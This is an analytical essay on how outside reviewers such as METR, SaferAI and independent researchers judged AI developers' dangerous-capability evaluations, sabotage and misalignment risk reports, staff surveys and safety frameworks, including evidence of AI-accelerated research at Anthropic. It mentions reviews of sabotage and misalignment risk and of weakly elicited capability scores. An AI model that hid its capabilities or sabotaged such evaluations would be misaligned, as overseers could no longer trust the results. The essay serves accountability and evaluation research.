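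The verdict, with its main premises included, might read as follows. In Anthropic's tests up to September 2026, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic therefore judges that Opus 5.5 can't replace a scarce expert in developing a novel weapon, even for a group that can afford many attempts, and it is no more confident of this than it was about Mythos 5.1. It would withdraw this judgement if a person with a stated level of training could get around those weaknesses in a stated amount of time. Only Anthropic can specify that training and time, and until it does, outsiders can't tell which result would have changed its verdict.

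## What outside reviewers found in published reports

Researchers outside the AI companies have checked several system cards and risk reports to see whether the evidence supports the developer's verdict. They usually agreed with the verdict but thought the developer hadn't shown it to be right. Some had only the public document, while METR eventually spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

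### Scores without an explanation

In 2025 an independent researcher compared the capability evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. The researcher found that the companies had left out most of the reasoning connecting their scores to their conclusions about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model included four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still judged that o3 was below its High threshold, which concerns meaningful help for novices, though a reader who saw only the scores would probably have guessed that o3 had reached it.

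OpenAI didn't say which scores would have changed the verdict. It also didn't defend the verdict by citing the gap between written tests and laboratory work, though the 153-person trial later gave that argument some support.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get people through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison, and mentioned open-ended red-teaming without giving results. A reader couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or that even an expert-level model would be safe.

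Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain them. In one trial, participants spent two days planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and those without Claude scored 25 percent. Anthropic set the threshold at 2.8 times that score, or 70 percent. Participants using Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent and those using Opus 4 scored 63 percent, so Opus 4 more than doubled the score and still fell below the threshold. An independent researcher called this threshold absurd. Anthropic could cite the critical failures in every plan from the Opus 4 trial as a defence, but it would still need to explain why plans become dangerous at 70 percent.

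The cybersecurity conclusions had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although one of its systems had solved 70 percent of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but it didn't give the new scores. The earlier model had already passed two of the three. Google DeepMind's scores, by contrast, were low enough to suggest that its models were safe.

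The researcher also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, which exceeded Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times as much as the successor's score did. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

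In the discussion that followed, one commenter supported this criticism, saying that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws and that his team was reporting some to the software's makers. Another partly defended the companies. He thought very high thresholds were reasonable because the tests don't require a model to keep track of a large project or learn over many weeks, so a high score was weak evidence of real ability. He still couldn't see why Anthropic would consider one of its two models dangerous and not the other. His defence supplies a missing premise, but if he is right about the tests, the company needs some other evidence for its verdict.

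Outsiders often can't interpret the other evidence either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked at the biological risk evaluations in the three companies' model cards. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered these the only results readers could clearly interpret, because the companies gave too little information about the rest. Anthropic used the most varied methods, which may well be closer to real misuse but also left readers with more results they couldn't interpret.

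### Agreement that rests on something else

Another researcher read the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and agreed with Anthropic that the model was very likely below the relevant thresholds for AI research, biology and cybersecurity. The researcher would have been much less sure from the card alone, and also relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, guesses about how Anthropic had run its tests, and an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big step up from earlier models.

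The card's evidence was weak in each area. The cybersecurity tests were mostly saturated, and Anthropic gave no threshold for them. The biology verdict depended mainly on a trial of written plans in which the model came extremely close to the threshold. For AI research, Anthropic asked its staff, and would treat the model as below the threshold if most thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. If 16 people answered, the model could still pass with seven saying it could do the job. The reviewer thought that even a quarter of the staff saying so would be a lot of evidence that the model might be over the threshold.

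A commenter questioned this review's assumption of continuity between models. The commenter speculated that Opus 4.5 had received much more reinforcement learning than Opus 4, partly because the newer model's lower price suggested that Anthropic now had hardware suited to such training. If so, the older models were a poorer guide to the new one than the reviewer had assumed.

After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, a group of outside researchers reviewed the verdict that it falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Based on the public evidence, they agreed with the verdict, but they objected that it depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. People could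 spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. At the salaries the reviewers cite, the people's time would cost between $300 and $750. The comparison is rough, partly because the model also had a graphics processor, but Anthropic could easily test whether the model's score rises with a bigger budget.

Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy. The reviewers found this highly concerning because the verdict depended so heavily on subjective judgement.

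### METR and the staff survey

METR saw more than the public versions of Anthropic's sabotage reports. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report for METR (2025), and an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR (2026). METR's most critical review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examines the argument in Anthropic's February report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

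Anthropic had little test evidence left to show that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them thought the model met the capability threshold.

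Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement with the survey's questions, details of how it had followed up on the answers, and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions on a shared Slack channel. The team then rated the reasoning behind five claims and recorded whether it agreed with each claim.

| Anthropic's claim, paraphrased | Reasoning | Did METR agree? |
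|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
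| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 percent, they would have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

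Five of the 16 people surveyed did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. But following up only on answers that implied a higher risk can bias a survey even without pressure, because it would not reveal whether any of the other 11 people had misread the question in the opposite direction.

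The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling its ASL-4 research threshold in or out, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the sample size minor problems. Even if the participants were a random sample, 15 direct answers, all low, would leave room for up to 18 percent of the staff to disagree, at 95 percent confidence. More answers would narrow that range but would not resolve METR's doubt that the staff could judge the model well. METR had this doubt because its own randomised trials had shown how hard it is for people to estimate how AI affects their work.

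METR's other main objection concerned the argument itself. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and progress might still become dramatically faster. A simple model shows why. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s and the steps follow one another, then

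overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/s].

If execution is 80 percent of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole process goes about 3.6 times as fast, with people still doing the other 20 percent. To double the overall pace, AI would only need to make execution about 2.7 times as fast. Real research might speed up less, since some experiments have to wait for computing time.

Anthropic had reason to expect this, because its recommendations for the industry in the same section cover models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet this description, but its argument was mostly about full automation, not acceleration.

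The report also treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous research, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI models with human experts in each field.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release it.

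The outside evidence also affected the grades, so a reviewer who knew less about the model could have given the same argument a worse grade. METR reserved the label "critical" for faults serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and gave no fault that label. It wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the faults critical if the answers weren't good enough.

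METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections. The first was to the phrase "none of the participants", which was inaccurate because fifteen participants had given a low answer and one, among the five people Anthropic contacted, had never directly answered the question. The second was to add the word "modest" to the description of the improved tools, to match the survey question. METR published its original review and an updated one that assumed these changes, and recommended the original to readers. Neither correction addressed the larger objections, which concerned what the survey could show and acceleration short of full automation.

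### A firmer disagreement in November

METR returned to the subject with much better access, seeing internal scores for unreleased models and interviewing the people who build them. Anthropic had said in its August 2026 report that its models were below an early-warning threshold for accelerating AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

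According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If this means 80 percent of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, with a range of 1.4 to 2.4. The threshold of 2 falls inside that range, so these figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. They also describe the situation in October, while the August verdict concerned earlier models.

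People still directed the research, so this was the partial automation that METR had said was missing from the February argument. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. They could be reporting honestly even if the overall gain was much smaller. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast.

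The new estimate also casts doubt on Anthropic's February statement that progress had been relatively steady over the previous year or so. Anthropic expressed low confidence in that claim, which was wise, since a change that began in October would have been hard to detect after four months.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they were commercially necessary and that explaining what drives the speed-up could help others accelerate too. He also promised a report on how Anthropic measured up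 to its own policy.

The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so readers have to trust METR on it much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy.

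METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### Rating the frameworks

The policy that a developer applies in its reports can also omit premises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The raters, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, gave each company a score on each criterion (780 scores in total), along with supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

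Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
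| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

The most important premise missing from threshold claims is how much risk the company accepts. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining this, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and reasons. Mowshowitz had the same concern about changed thresholds.

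Scores for oversight varied more. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, but Anthropic got 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25 percent each. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These percentages measure what the frameworks promise on paper. A company could score well and break its promises, or score poorly despite careful practices that it never wrote down. The raters looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and scoring required judgement. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They took their standard from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the raters. That standard draws on the practices of nuclear power stations, so a reader who doubts that AI companies should follow them has reason to give the scores less weight. The ratings date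 from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

### Three kinds of fault

Most of the reviewers' objections concern a premise that the developer left unstated, stated without enough support, or got wrong.

| Fault | Example | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A model can match experts on OpenAI's biology tests without meaningfully helping novices | Stating the premise, then testing it |
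| Stated but unsupported | Ruling out full automation is enough to consider the risk from automated research low | Evidence about how much partial automation speeds up research |
| False | None of the 16 people surveyed thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold | Correcting the statement and checking whether the verdict still holds |

The most common fault these reviews found was an unstated premise. The 2025 comparison found one in nearly every verdict it examined, and the Opus 4.5 card gave no argument for its cybersecurity verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a general reason for this. Companies don't usually make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She worries that talk of "auditing" companies' safety is premature. STREAM, the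 reporting checklist described earlier, would make many of the missing premises explicit, at least for biology and chemistry.

In risk reports, where Anthropic has to argue for its ratings, reviewers more often found premises that it stated but did not support. The reanalysis that found several published tests too small for the claims attached to them is another example. Mowshowitz found a related problem in Anthropic's August report. He wrote that the company essentially conceded his objections at several points but kept its conclusions.

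Reviewers have caught few false premises, probably because they can't tell from a report alone whether a statement about a company's internal systems is true. METR found the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had described the follow-ups in private correspondence. Anthropic itself disclosed the more serious case, the gap in its biological filters.

Reviewers choose documents that interest them, so these reviews are not a random sample. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes more and gives more outsiders access. Reviewers can't find faults in a company's reasoning this way if it publishes no results. In 2025, for example, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but didn't share the results.

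### The reviewers' own premises

METR's agreement in May also relied on assumptions, including that if Opus 4.6 could automate a dangerous field of research, someone would have done so within a few months and the public would have heard. A company or government that succeeded might keep it secret, so the absence of reports is better evidence about ordinary users than about the groups with the most to gain.

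The reviewers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reader of the Opus 4.5 card relied partly on METR's task measurements, and METR relied partly on its own tests in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. If those tests underestimated both models, both reviews would be wrong in the same direction.

METR has close links to the companies it reviews. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that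 Anthropic couldn't withdraw. These are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and later that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it had denied reaching. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they went looking for it.

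Anthropic's control over publication is a more specific problem. It could veto the whole May review and the whole October misalignment review, though it made no redactions in either. Readers normally can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem in May by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR said the terms of its November review of automated research let Anthropic redact non-public information, and let METR disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed.

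Reviewers who depend on a developer for information have to trust what it tells them. After its 2025 review of the sabotage report, METR said it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them. METR's strongest disagreement with Anthropic came from the review in which it had the deepest access. The models were also more capable by then, so access may not fully explain the disagreement. Still, the disagreement is a reason to give less weight to a reviewer's agreement when the reviewer has seen only what the developer chose to publish.
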